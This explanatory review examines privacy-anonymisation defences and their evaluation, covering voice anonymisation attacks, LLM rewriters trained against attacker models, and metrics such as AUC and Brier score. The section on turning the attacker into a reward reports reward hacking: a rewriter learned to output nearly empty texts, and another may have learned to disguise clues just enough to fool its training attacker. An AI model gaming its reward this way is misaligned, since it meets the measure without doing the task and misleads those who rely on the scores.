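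The most effective countermeasure was DAP, a cleaning program trained on speech that contained deliberate perturbations. It removed almost all of the protection for noise limits up to 0.3. Panariello and colleagues argue that the defence still deters attackers because DAP needs a lot of computing power. That may discourage a casual attacker, but someone who wants to identify a particular person needs to clean only a few enrolment recordings.

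An attacker might also leave the enrolment recordings unanonymised. The ignorant attacker does this and fails, but its verifier was never trained to match ordinary voices to their anonymised versions. An attacker with the anonymisation software could train a verifier on pairs of original and anonymised recordings from the same speakers, then compare original enrolment recordings directly with anonymised speech. Panariello and colleagues did not test this attack.

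### Separate teams

After the Attacker Challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues argued that different teams should build the defences and the attacks, and that both sides should keep revising their work. When one group builds both, a weak attack makes its defence look better, and the group can't tell from the results that the attack was weak. Teams in the Attacker Challenge had an incentive to build strong attacks, because the organisers ranked them by how far they lowered the EER.

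The designers of a defence can also weaken an attacker by accident. In 2024, the organisers retrained the verifiers, but each team supplied the anonymised speech for the training. One team, whose systems included the one that scored 40.4%, didn't randomise the voices in its training recordings as the rules required. According to the organisers, such a mismatch can weaken the attacker and lead to an overestimate of privacy. A separate team with access to the anonymisation software could prepare its own training data.

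One round of outside attacks isn't enough, because later designers will know the winning methods. The organisers made the 2026 attacker stronger and gave it to the competing teams, who could again use its scores to choose between versions of their systems. A fresh test would need attackers those teams had not been able to run.

An attack built by a separate team isn't necessarily strong, and a defence's own designers sometimes find the best one. Yibo Bai led the development of DAP, the program that undid most of the perturbation defence, before working on that defence.

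## What does a language-model rewriter learn when the attacker is its reward?

Some rewriters use a few comments from an attacker on each text, without changing the weights of the language model that does the rewriting. Others use the attacker's score to train the model, which gives it far more chances to learn that attacker's weaknesses. GRASP, the system from Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, learns from about 40,000 scored rewrites.

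### Advice from the attacker

In 2024, Staab and colleagues tested a rewriter that takes the attacker's advice on 426 real Reddit profiles, trying to hide eight attributes such as age, occupation and income. The attacking and rewriting models both saw only the latest version of the text, so the attacker commented only on clues that were still there. In the most private setup, GPT-4 was the attacker and the rewriter, and it also graded the results.

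| Text given to GPT-4 | Attributes it inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Microsoft's Azure tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

The paper reports that three rounds of feedback lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 45.3%. But 66.3% is the score for Azure's masked text, so accuracy drops by about 41 points from the original text.

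The attacker's comments seemed to help a lot. GPT-4 did worse after five rounds of rewriting without them than after two rounds with them, and the final difference was about 10 points. But the model that graded both versions had also written the comments, so some of the advantage could have been specific to GPT-4.

To check for this, Staab and colleagues graded the feedback-guided rewrites again with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B. The three models' grades were close for four rounds. After the fifth, GPT-4's grades overstated its own protection by about 4%. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, found less than GPT-4 did, so using only them as outside attackers would have made the rewrites look safer than they were.

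The gap was probably small because the rewriter had only five rounds of advice and was not trained to fool GPT-4. The graders may also miss the same things, since all are general-purpose language models and none was trained on rewritten text.

The rewriter was much better at removing specific facts than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the author's city in 1.3% of cases where the city was known, but could still name the country in 46.1%. Some of its correct guesses came from the topic alone. In one case, the rewriter had removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about lipstick shades, and GPT-4 still guessed that the author was a woman. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each correct guess came from direct evidence or statistical bias, and it relied on bias more often after rewriting. An attacker's confidence therefore provides information beyond its accuracy,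 and later systems use that confidence in training.

### Copying the loop into a small model

Anonymising a text with GPT-4 means sending the private text to OpenAI. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (Kim, Jeon and Shin, 2025) avoids this with SEAL, which trains a small model to run the whole loop on the user's own computer.

Kim and colleagues started with the synthetic comments from Yukhymenko and colleagues. GPT-4o rewrote comments from 275 invented people for up to three rounds, also acting as the attacker and the judge of utility. Kim and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on the results in two stages. In the first, it learned to turn an earlier version of a comment into a later one that was more private and no less useful. It also learned to infer attributes and judge utility, so that it could criticise its own work. In the second stage, it saw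 pairs of rewrites and learned to prefer the better one.

A rewrite counted as more private if the attacker inferred fewer attributes from it. If two rewrites tied, the one that left the attacker less confident counted as more private. Including confidence in the comparison lowered inference accuracy on ordinary comments from 46.4% to 37.9% in a test of the finished model.

The final evaluation used 25 people whose comments had played no part in training. The main set had 723 ordinary comments, and the hard set had 500 texts that conveyed personal facts through the whole story instead of a few words. After three rounds of self-criticism, inference accuracy dropped from 62.5% to 26.3% on the main set and from 84.6% to 50.5% on the hard set.

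Kim and colleagues name GPT-4 as the grader in one part of the paper and GPT-4.1-mini in another. Both are OpenAI models, as is the in-loop attacker, GPT-4o. The grader is therefore less independent of the attacker than another company's model would be, because models from one developer may have learned from similar data.

SEAL often protects privacy by making text vague. One comment reads "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", which suggests that the author lives in Japan. After five rounds, GPT-4o's version still mentioned vending machines in structures. SEAL's version was "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which removes the clue about Japan but also the subject of the comment.

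Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *Look Twice before You Leap* when they tested SEAL on real Reddit posts about health. An attacker recovered the health facts 2.3% of the time from the rewrites and 49.4% of the time from the originals, but the rewrites shared few words with the original posts. The results table gives the rewrites 9.8 out of 10 for preserving meaning and 2.2 for readability. These two scores are probably swapped, since Kim and colleagues had found SEAL's output very readable and the low word overlap suggests a loss of meaning.

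### Turning the attacker into a reward

SEAL learns from a fixed collection of GPT-4o's rewrites. GRASP begins with the same first stage of training, then has the model write new versions. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage scores these versions, acting as both attacker and judge.

For a text with n attributes to hide, the privacy reward is

r_p = 0.7(1 − k/n) + 0.3(1 − c).

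Here k is the number of attributes the attacker guesses with confidence, and c is its average confidence in those guesses. If it makes no confident guess, r_p is 1. The judge gives a utility score r_u, the average of its scores for readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented content. The full reward is

R = 0.9r_p + 0.1r_u,

provided the rewrite passes two checks. Its utility must be at least 0.55, and it must have between half and twice as many words as the original. A rewrite that fails either check gets −1.

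Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh added the length rule because the model had learned to produce nearly empty texts, which leak nothing. The minimum utility score stops the rewrites from losing more meaning with each round. When they removed this minimum, privacy improved at every round, but by the third round utility had fallen to 65.0% on the main set, compared with 73.0% for the full version.

The weights alone would do little to protect the meaning. For example, in the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", the only fact to hide is the author's low income. If the attacker guesses "low" with 90% confidence, r_p is 0.03. Removing the clue raises r_p to 1 and adds 0.87 to the full reward, while letting utility drop from 1 to the minimum of 0.55 subtracts only 0.045.

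The minimum applies to an average, so a perfectly readable sentence that invents nothing passes with a score of 2/3 even if it preserves none of the original meaning. GRASP's final version of the rent comment, "It can be expensive to find a place to live," is clear and true but leaves out the writer's situation.

### Rewarding wrong guesses

GRASP penalises every confident guess, including wrong ones. The obvious alternative is to penalise only correct guesses, since those are the ones that reveal something true. With the rent comment, the two rules would give these privacy rewards:

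| What the rewrite does | Attacker's guess | Penalise any confident guess | Penalise only correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the clue | Low income, 90% confident | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Makes the clue misleading | High income, 90% confident | 0.03 | 1 |
| Removes the clue | No confident guess | 1 | 1 |

If the reward penalises only correct guesses, the rewriter scores as well by misleading the attacker as by removing the clue. Misleading may even score slightly higher, because a small change in wording usually preserves more of the text. The defence that reversed the vocabulary cue on the imaginary forum had the same incentive. Penalising any confident guess, whether right or wrong, removes that incentive.

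Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a version of the rewriter with the correct-guesses rule and graded it with GLM-5, a stronger model than the frozen attacker. They report inference accuracy of 25.2% on the main set and 43.0% on the hard set, compared with 23.4% and 37.7% for the full version. Their explanation is that the rewriter had learned to disguise clues just well enough that the frozen attacker failed to detect them, but GLM-5 still could.

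The hard-set comparison is less convincing than it looks, because it uses different numbers of rewriting rounds. For each version, they chose the round with the best balance of privacy and utility. On the hard set, this was the second round for the correct-guesses version and the third for the full one. The results at equal rounds are much closer:

| Round | Main set, full version | Main set, correct guesses only | Hard set, full version | Hard set, correct guesses only |
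|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 38.3% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 30.1% | 43.6% | 43.0% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 25.2% | 37.7% | 39.5% |

The largest difference is 2 points, and the full version's own scores vary by more than that within the paper. Its first-round result on the main set is 37.8% in this experiment but 31.9% in the main results. Its third-round result there is 25.2%, the same as the correct-guesses version's.

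They also don't report how often the frozen attacker guessed correctly under each rule. If the rewriter had learned to disguise clues, the correct-guesses version should have done unusually well against the frozen attacker and worse against GLM-5. Without the frozen attacker's scores, disguise is a plausible but untested explanation.

The reasoning behind GRASP's rule is still sound, but the rule works only for clues that the frozen attacker can detect. If that attacker doesn't connect "RS" in the Swiss student's comment with army training, it will make no confident guess about the author's sex, and the rewriter will get the full privacy reward for leaving "RS" in. An attacker that does make the connection can then infer the author's sex, even though the rewriter did nothing to mislead the first attacker.

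### Training without the confidence term

Removing confidence from the reward had a much larger effect. GLM-5 then inferred 62.6% of the attributes on the main set and 77.3% on the hard set, almost the same as from the original texts (62.0% and 78.1%). Before this stage of training, the rewriter had lowered these figures to 38.8% and 56.4%, so training with the incomplete reward undid most of its earlier progress.

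Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh explain that counting exposed attributes is too coarse. How strongly training favours a rewrite depends on how it compares with its group of eight:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the attacker still guesses the low income from all eight versions of the rent comment, a simple count gives every version the same privacy score, so the model gets no extra reward for any version that made the attacker much less sure.

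The utility score probably made this worse. When the privacy scores tie, only utility separates the rewrites, and the most useful rewrite is a copy of the original. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven rewrites tie and one scores slightly higher, its advantage is about 2.6 no matter how small its lead is. The model would therefore learn to change as little as possible. GLM-5's utility scores of 99.2% on the main set and 99.6% on the hard set fit this explanation.

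Another experiment removed the attacker's comments that the rewriter normally reads between rounds. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report worse privacy without them, but they again compare results from different rounds. When the number of rounds was the same, the version without comments was more private in five of six comparisons and half a point less private in the other, though its utility was lower. A model that has learned what to hide during training may not need much advice while rewriting.

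### How strong was the outside test?

GRASP's frozen attacker is based on Llama 3.1 8B. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh graded GRASP's rewrites with three models from other families, GLM-5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so the graders were better separated from the training attacker than in SEAL. The overall score was the relative drop in inference accuracy minus the relative loss of utility. With each system at its best round, GRASP scored higher than SEAL on both sets of texts with all three graders. Across all graders, sets and rounds, GRASP led in 33 of 36 comparisons.

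This agreement partly reflects utility. On the hard set, GLM-5 inferred slightly more from GRASP's rewrites than from SEAL's in each of the first three rounds. GRASP still had the better overall score in the second and third rounds because it preserved more of the text. From the fourth round, GRASP's rewrites were also more private. After five rounds, GLM-5's accuracy was 33.2% on GRASP's rewrites and 37.7% on SEAL's.

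The averages also hide large differences between attributes. The table shows GLM-5's results on the main set after two rounds, when both systems had their best overall scores.

| Attribute | Original | SEAL | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 76.2% | 55.1% | 60.0% |
| Education | 64.5% | 41.6% | 26.6% |
| Sex | 88.3% | 45.0% | 41.7% |
| Income | 56.1% | 45.7% | 60.7% |
| Location | 47.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
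| Marital status | 63.5% | 32.4% | 40.9% |
| Occupation | 57.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Place of birth | 32.1% | 7.1% | 50.0% |
| Average | 62.0% | 26.2% | 26.0% |

The averages are almost identical, but GRASP was worse than SEAL on five attributes and better on only two. GLM-5 identified place of birth and income more often from GRASP's rewrites than from the original comments.

The birthplace result may be mostly noise. Only about 28 comments seem to have had a birthplace to hide, since most scores are multiples of 1/28. GRASP's figure also fell to 12.5% in the third round and returned to 50.0% in the fourth. On the hard set, which had better evidence of birthplace, accuracy dropped from 90.8% to about 12%. Someone who mainly wants to hide a birthplace still can't rely on the overall average.

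Accuracy has another weakness as a measure of protection, because it treats a wrong guess and a refusal to guess as the same. After four rounds, GLM-5 identified the author's sex correctly 25.0% of the time, half the rate expected from a coin flip. It must often have named the wrong sex or declined to answer, and those outcomes have very different consequences if an attacker can learn from experience.

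None of the three graders had trained on rewritten text. An attacker with GRASP could run labelled comments through it and learn which kinds of vague sentences go with which kinds of commenters. If people with low incomes complain about rent more often than others, then "It can be expensive to find a place to live" is still evidence about income. GLM-5 may not treat it as a clue, but an attacker trained on hundreds of such sentences labelled with income might.

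### How other systems separate attacker and grader

*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) used the reward that GRASP avoids. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite text and to infer attributes, then rewarded the model whenever its own attacker guessed wrong. The reward gave equal weight to keeping the original wording.

The reward stage barely improved privacy. The attacker's first guess was wrong for 62.6% of attributes before it and 63.7% after. With 200 test texts, chance could explain the difference. Training was also short, with only two rewrites per text and 200 steps, so this isn't a strong test of whether the reward teaches disguise. Shao and colleagues don't name the model that graded privacy, so readers can't tell whether it was the attacker from training.

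In one of their examples, a small change in the attacker's guesses was enough to count as a success on such a measure. A woman had written about travelling with her husband. After the first rewrite changed "husband" to "partner", the attacker guessed "married", then "in relation". After the next rewrite, it made the same two guesses in the opposite order, and Shao and colleagues counted her as protected. The attacker's certainty had also fallen from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, which is better evidence of protection than the change in order.

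Duan and colleagues tried to solve a different problem. A small model acting as the attacker often reports clues that aren't there, and the rewriter damages the text by trying to remove them. Their system, RLAA, adds an arbitrator that checks each supposed leak. The rewriter acts only on leaks that the arbitrator accepts, and it stops when none remain.

All three roles can use the same small model on the user's computer, while a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, grades the result. With Llama 3 8B, RLAA lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 21.3% on a set of synthetic conversations. Without an arbitrator, the same loop lowered it further, to 19.5%, but its utility was 73.0%, compared with 87.9% for RLAA. On the health posts, RLAA was better on both measures.

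Three human annotators found that the Llama arbitrator accepted about 95% of the real leaks it was shown. The arbitrator can't catch leaks that the small attacker never reports. The larger grader can detect some of those, so it is a useful check on the whole system.

Loiseau and colleagues separate tuning from testing the least, because the measures that guide their search for better instructions also define success on the task. The search starts with a simple score that averages privacy and utility. If progress stalls with computing budget left, it switches to more detailed feedback, which can include the evaluator's reasoning. For clinical cases, the privacy measure is the distance between the original and rewritten texts according to LUAR, the same writing-style model that proved unreliable in the TAROT experiments.

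The table lists the attacker and grader for each system. The final column gives the share of attributes that the grader inferred before and after rewriting.

| System | Attacker in the loop | Grader | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 loop, Staab and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4, checked with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B | 86.7% to 41.6%; other models find about 4% more at the end |
| SEAL, Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o for the training data, then SEAL itself | GPT-4 or GPT-4.1-mini | Main set, 62.5% to 26.3%; hard set, 84.6% to 50.5% |
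| GRASP, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh | Frozen copy of the trained Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-5, checked with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS | Main set, 62.0% to 19.5%; hard set, 78.1% to 33.2% |
| AgentStealth, Shao and colleagues | Its own trained Llama 3.1 8B | Not named | 36.3% after rewriting |
| RLAA, Duan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, checked with GPT-4o | Conversations, 44.4% to 21.3%; health posts, 49.4% to 11.4% |
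| Evolved instructions, Loiseau and colleagues | The task's own privacy measure | The same measure | No single figure, because the five tasks use different measures |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the texts and graders differ. Even on the same hard set, Kim and colleagues' grader inferred 84.6% of the attributes from the original texts, while GLM-5 inferred 78.1%. A lower score after rewriting could be partly due to a weaker grader.

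Duan and colleagues also ran RLAA with DeepSeek in all three roles, which gives a rough indication of how much it matters when the attacker and grader are the same model. DeepSeek then graded the text it had helped to protect. On the synthetic conversations, its accuracy was 20.9%, almost the same as the 21.3% it got when Llama ran the loop. On the health posts, its accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 11.4% when Llama ran the loop, so DeepSeek's loop protected those posts less well.

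DeepSeek's rewrites therefore gained no obvious privacy advantage from being graded by the same model. But they preserved more of the original text, which may have left more clues and hidden an advantage. A cleaner comparison would have several models grade both sets of rewrites at the same level of utility.

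## What does AUC show that accuracy hides?

An attacker that rarely identifies an author's sex correctly, as GLM-5 did on some of GRASP's rewrites, may be unable to tell the sexes apart or may keep choosing the wrong one. AUC would be near 0.5 in the first case and far below 0.5 in the second, because it measures how the attacker ranks people and does not depend on the cutoff between "male" and "female".

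Calculating AUC requires a score for each person, such as the attacker's probability that the author is male. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(man's score > woman's score) + ½ P(scores are equal).

Suppose an attacker gives four men scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and three women scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The table compares every man with every woman and gives 1 for each pair in which the man has the higher score.

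| | Woman, 0.6 | Woman, 0.4 | Woman, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Man, 0.6 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Man, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 9.5 out of 12, so the AUC is 0.79.

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of men an attacker correctly calls male against the share of women it wrongly calls male, as the threshold for answering "male" moves from high to low. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that this area equals the result of comparing pairs.

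Chance-level AUC is always 0.5, whatever the mix of people. On a forum where 80% of authors are men, an attacker that always answers "male" gives everyone the same score, so every pair of one man and one woman is a tie and its AUC is 0.5.

An evaluator has to record the attacker's probabilities to get the full benefit of AUC. If the evaluator records only "male" or "female" answers, AUC is just the average of the share of men and the share of women that the attacker identifies correctly.

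### When only the threshold is wrong

Suppose a test has equal numbers of men and women. On the original texts, the attacker gives every man a score of 0.8 and every woman 0.2. After the defence has changed the texts, it gives every man 0.4 and every woman 0.1.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the attacker now calls everyone female, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as chance. But every man still scores higher than every woman, so the AUC is still 1.0, and an attacker who moved the cut-off to 0.25 would be right about everyone. An attacker who knew that half the authors were men could do this without any labelled examples, by calling the top-scoring half male.

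AUC stays the same under any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes it as a measure of potential predictive ability.

A shift like this can easily happen by accident. A rewriter that removes the most obvious male cues will lower most men's scores, even if enough weaker cues remain to rank those men above the women. Language models also tend to favour one answer, such as whichever option comes first. Duong and colleagues reported AUC partly because a constant preference for one answer can't change it.

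### When the ranking is reversed

An AUC of 0.1 means that the woman scores higher than the man in 90% of pairs. Subtracting every score from 1 would reverse the order and give an AUC of 0.9, so both values indicate the same amount of signal. The useful measure is the distance from 0.5, |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0.4 in both cases. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that an attacker with an AUC of 0 separates the groups perfectly but labels them the wrong way round.

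In the imaginary forum where a defence alters vocabulary, the attacker that reads only vocabulary has an AUC of 0.9 on the original texts. Its AUC falls to 0.5 when the defence randomises the vocabulary and to 0.1 when the defence reverses it. A designer trying to minimise AUC would choose reversal, as would one trying to minimise accuracy, but one trying to bring AUC as close as possible to 0.5 would choose randomisation.

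To use a reversed ranking, an attacker has to know that it is reversed. When the AUC is as low as 0.1, a few labelled examples are usually enough to find this out.

### The sex-swapping test

Duong and colleagues built SWAP to see which privacy scores would be misleading if an editor reversed the words about a person's sex instead of removing them. They started from the output of SACC-mask, an editor that redacts words revealing a person's sex or occupation. Wherever SACC-mask had redacted a word about sex, SWAP inserted the opposite-sex form. The two sets of texts were otherwise almost identical.

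The main test used 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions, after software had removed names and other identifiers. GPT-4o-mini was the attacker. The *clipped leakage score* averages the values from the leakage formula given earlier, with negative values counted as zero, so a lower score is supposed to mean better privacy.

| Version of the text | Clipped leakage, sex and occupation | AUC, sex | Distance from 0.5 |
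|---|---|---|---|
| SWAP | 0.536 | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| Adaptive (Loiseau and colleagues' evolved instructions) | 0.581 | 0.734 | 0.234 |
| Global ladder (replaces listed words with broader terms) | 0.628 | 0.719 | 0.219 |
| SACC (uses neutral words such as "they") | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.219 |
| Global mask (redacts every listed word) | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.237 |
| SACC-mask | 0.659 | 0.739 | 0.239 |
| No further editing | 0.842 | 0.888 | 0.388 |
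| INTACT (mainly targets identifiers) | 0.853 | 0.955 | 0.455 |

SWAP ranked first of the eight on clipped leakage but sixth by the distance of its AUC from 0.5. It misled GPT-4o-mini on 74% of the people, meaning the model gave their true sex a probability more than 0.05 lower than it did without any text. For 69% of them, the model gave the true sex a probability below 1%.

Duong and colleagues then told GPT-4o-mini about the swap and asked again. The average probability of the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and the model favoured the true sex for 80% of the people. The distance from 0.5 rose to 0.382, which implies an AUC of about 0.88. That is almost the same as with no further editing, so SWAP hid very little from an attacker that had been told about the swap.

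They had expected it to recover sex almost perfectly. It may have fallen short because some of the original descriptions gave little indication of sex. The swap also changes pronouns and family words but not medical facts, so a pregnant patient may be called "he". That patient is still probably a woman, but an attacker that reverses every cue could treat the pregnancy as a sign of a man and get the patient's sex wrong.

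Telling GPT-4o-mini how the other editors worked didn't improve its AUC. Its AUC was 0.739 without SACC-mask's rules and 0.738 with them, and on the global ladder's texts its AUC fell from 0.719 to 0.667. An attacker can't recover a redacted pronoun by reversing a rule, because "he" and "she" leave the same mark.

Ordinary editors can also mislead an attacker, even though they aren't designed to. SACC-mask misled GPT-4o-mini for 26% of the people, and the model was wrong in this way for 14% even with no further editing. SACC reduced the share of people whose sex leaked by 27.4 percentage points, and 10.1 of those points came from people for whom the attacker now leaned towards the wrong sex. Duong and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean an attacker could recover the truth, since these editors follow no rule that an attacker could reverse.

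The ranking on clipped leakage also depended on the texts. Duong and colleagues predicted that SWAP would again do well on 144 court judgments, but it came fourth. It still came first on those judgments by accuracy and two other common measures, the Brier score and log loss.

### Why bad forecasts can look like privacy

The Brier score and log loss are sound measures of how good a forecast is. If p is the probability that the attacker gives to the true value, the version of the Brier score used here is (1 − p)², and log loss is −ln p. Both are zero for a perfect forecast and rise as the attacker becomes more confident in the wrong answer, but a worse forecast does not necessarily mean more privacy.

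An attacker that has no information about someone's sex should assign each option a probability of 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a defence makes the attacker assign the true sex a probability of only 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98. Anyone who reads a higher Brier score as more privacy will therefore prefer a defence that misleads the attacker to one that removes the information it needs. Accuracy has the same problem, because an attacker that is always wrong scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

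The table gives the results for sex. The figures in the last column come from a slightly larger set of people, but SWAP's scores without the rule were almost the same on both sets.

| Measure | Blind guess | SACC-mask | SWAP | SWAP, attacker told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 80.5% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.242 | 0.723 | 0.146 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 1.33 | 14.51 | 0.58 |
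| Distance of AUC from 0.5 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.382 |

On the first three measures, SWAP looks much more private than SACC-mask until the attacker learns the rule. But SWAP's AUC is farther from 0.5 than SACC-mask's both before and after the attacker learns it.

Comparing each figure with a blind guess makes the misdirection easier to spot. SWAP's Brier score and log loss are far worse than those of an attacker that ignored the text, which can only happen if the text misleads the attacker. SACC-mask's log loss is also worse than a blind guess, even though the attacker is right about two-thirds of the time, because the attacker is too confident when it is wrong.

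Log loss is more fragile than the Brier score. It becomes infinite if the attacker gives the true answer a probability of zero, so evaluators have to set a minimum probability. Lowering that minimum from one in a billion to one in a trillion raised SWAP's log loss from 12.87 to 14.51. The Brier score can't exceed 1 and needs no minimum.

### Does the attacker's confidence help?

Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, proposed looking at the attacker's confidence alongside its accuracy. They count the result as privacy if both fall, and as deception if accuracy falls but confidence stays high. They asked three language models to rewrite synthetic comments, once to hide a fact and once to suggest a false one. Llama 3.3 70B then guessed the fact and gave its confidence.

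They measured both quantities in bits, relative to a guess from the topic alone. Converting the results for GPT-4.1's rewrites back to percentages gives these approximate changes for sex, averaged over topics:

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Fall in attacker's accuracy | Fall in attacker's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the author's sex | 37% | 16% |
| Suggest the other sex | 79% | 4% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the misleading rewrites were much better. The small fall in confidence shows that Llama still thought it knew the answer.

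Paudel and colleagues also report that deception often made the attacker more confident about its mistakes. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they tested only whether confidence had fallen, and not finding a fall doesn't show that confidence rose.

Confidence helps spot misdirection, but it would not reveal a threshold shift. In the earlier example, the attacker's scores moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. Its average confidence in its answers fell from 80% to 75%, and its accuracy from 100% to 50%. The AUC stayed at 1.0, even though both changes look like better privacy.

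Misdirection can also cause harm. Paudel and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends health care or financial products based on inferred age. A person whose text suggests the wrong age could get the wrong recommendations, even if nobody learns their true age.

### Random replacement

Some defences that write false information cannot be undone. Suppose an editor flips a fair coin for each person and uses male words for heads and female words for tails. About half the texts will give the true sex, but nobody can tell which ones.

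The table compares this with a fixed swap. It assumes that there are equal numbers of men and women, that the edited words are the only clue, and that an attacker gives 95% probability to the sex those words indicate.

| Edit | Accuracy | Clipped leakage | AUC | Best accuracy if told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Redaction | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Fixed swap | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
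| Coin flip | 50% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |

Clipped leakage gives the fixed swap a perfect score and the coin flip a mediocre one, although only the coin flip hides the person's sex. Under the coin flip, leakage is 0.9 for each person whose coin gives the true sex, and confident mistakes about everyone else count as zero instead of offsetting it. AUC, by contrast, treats the coin flip and redaction alike.

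The protection depends on the coin being fair. If an editor instead swaps each pronoun independently with 30% probability, most pronouns will usually still be correct. In a text with nine pronouns, an attacker who guesses with the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

It also depends on removing the other clues to a person's sex. Under SACC, the sex of 874 people in the medical texts still leaked to GPT-4o-mini. About a third of their texts contained a sex-specific medical term, such as a reference to pregnancy, which random pronouns would not hide.

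### What AUC misses

AUC describes one attacker, just as accuracy does. Duong and colleagues tested three attackers on the medical texts edited by SACC and got AUCs of 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.62 for a simple classifier trained on the edited texts, and 0.54 for one that counted traces of the editing rules.

Combining different groups of people can also give a misleading AUC. On the court judgments, before any further editing, GPT-4o-mini's AUC for guessing sex was 0.98 for the first person named in each judgment and 0.32 for everyone else. The model seems to have given the first person's sex when asked about the others. When Duong and colleagues scored those answers against the first person's sex, the AUC was 0.99. The AUC for both groups together was 0.53, which would suggest that the text revealed almost nothing about anyone's sex.

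A third problem arises when the scores separate the groups but neither group consistently scores higher. Suppose every woman scores 0.5, half the men score 0.1 and the other half score 0.9. The man scores higher in half of the man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.5. But an attacker who uses two thresholds, and calls everyone below 0.3 or above 0.7 male, is right every time. A rewriter could produce this pattern by overcorrecting some men's texts and missing the clues in others.

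Such patterns occur in real data. *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve* gives a medical example, in which both low and high haemoglobin during pregnancy can lead to low birth weight, so doctors need two cut-offs.

*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) simulates a less extreme case. Both groups' scores followed bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one group and 3 in the other. The average AUC over 10,000 runs was 0.50001. An attacker who guessed the narrow group for scores close to zero and the wide group for all others would be right about 96% of the time.

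Plotting the two groups' scores would show the problem. An evaluator can also train a small classifier that could learn to use two thresholds on the scores.

### How far from 0.5 is far enough?

Even an attacker that knows nothing will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite sample. If its scores have the same distribution in both groups, the standard error of the AUC is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)),

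where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. This follows from the variance in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020).

With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the AUC is 0.029. AUC is approximately normal in large samples, so about 95% of tests on an attacker that guesses at random would give an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. A measured AUC of 0.54 therefore doesn't establish a leak or rule one out, since a true AUC of 0.58 could easily produce the same result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.54, an evaluator would need about 800 people in each group.

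The standard error of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Only 14 of the 98 people named first in the court judgments were women, so the standard error at chance is about 0.084. GPT-4o-mini's AUC on SACC's version of those texts was 0.616, only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

The AUC's distance from 0.5 can't be negative, so chance deviations don't average out to zero. With 200 people in each group, an attacker that guesses at random will be about 0.023 away from 0.5 on average. If several defences are all close to chance, their ranking may therefore reflect only luck.

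The formula can also make the result look more precise than it is. In Grendár's simulation, with 1,000 people in each group, the AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.0155, while the formula gives 0.0129. The formula assumes that both groups have the same distribution, which was false here even though the true AUC was 0.5. Several texts by the same author also provide less information than the same number of texts by different authors. Duong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole documents and recalculating the AUC each time.

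Even when an AUC close to 0.5 is reliable, a few people can still be at serious risk. Suppose 10 of 200 men score higher than every woman, while the attacker has no information about the other 190. The AUC is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, which is within one standard error of chance. But an attacker who sets a high enough threshold can identify those 10 men with no false matches. For this reason, some researchers also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

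## Do defences for training data show the same gap?

A trained model can reveal facts about the people whose records it was trained on, even if nobody releases those records. In *membership inference*, an attacker studies a model's behaviour to decide whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on its own patients' records, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person was a patient there.

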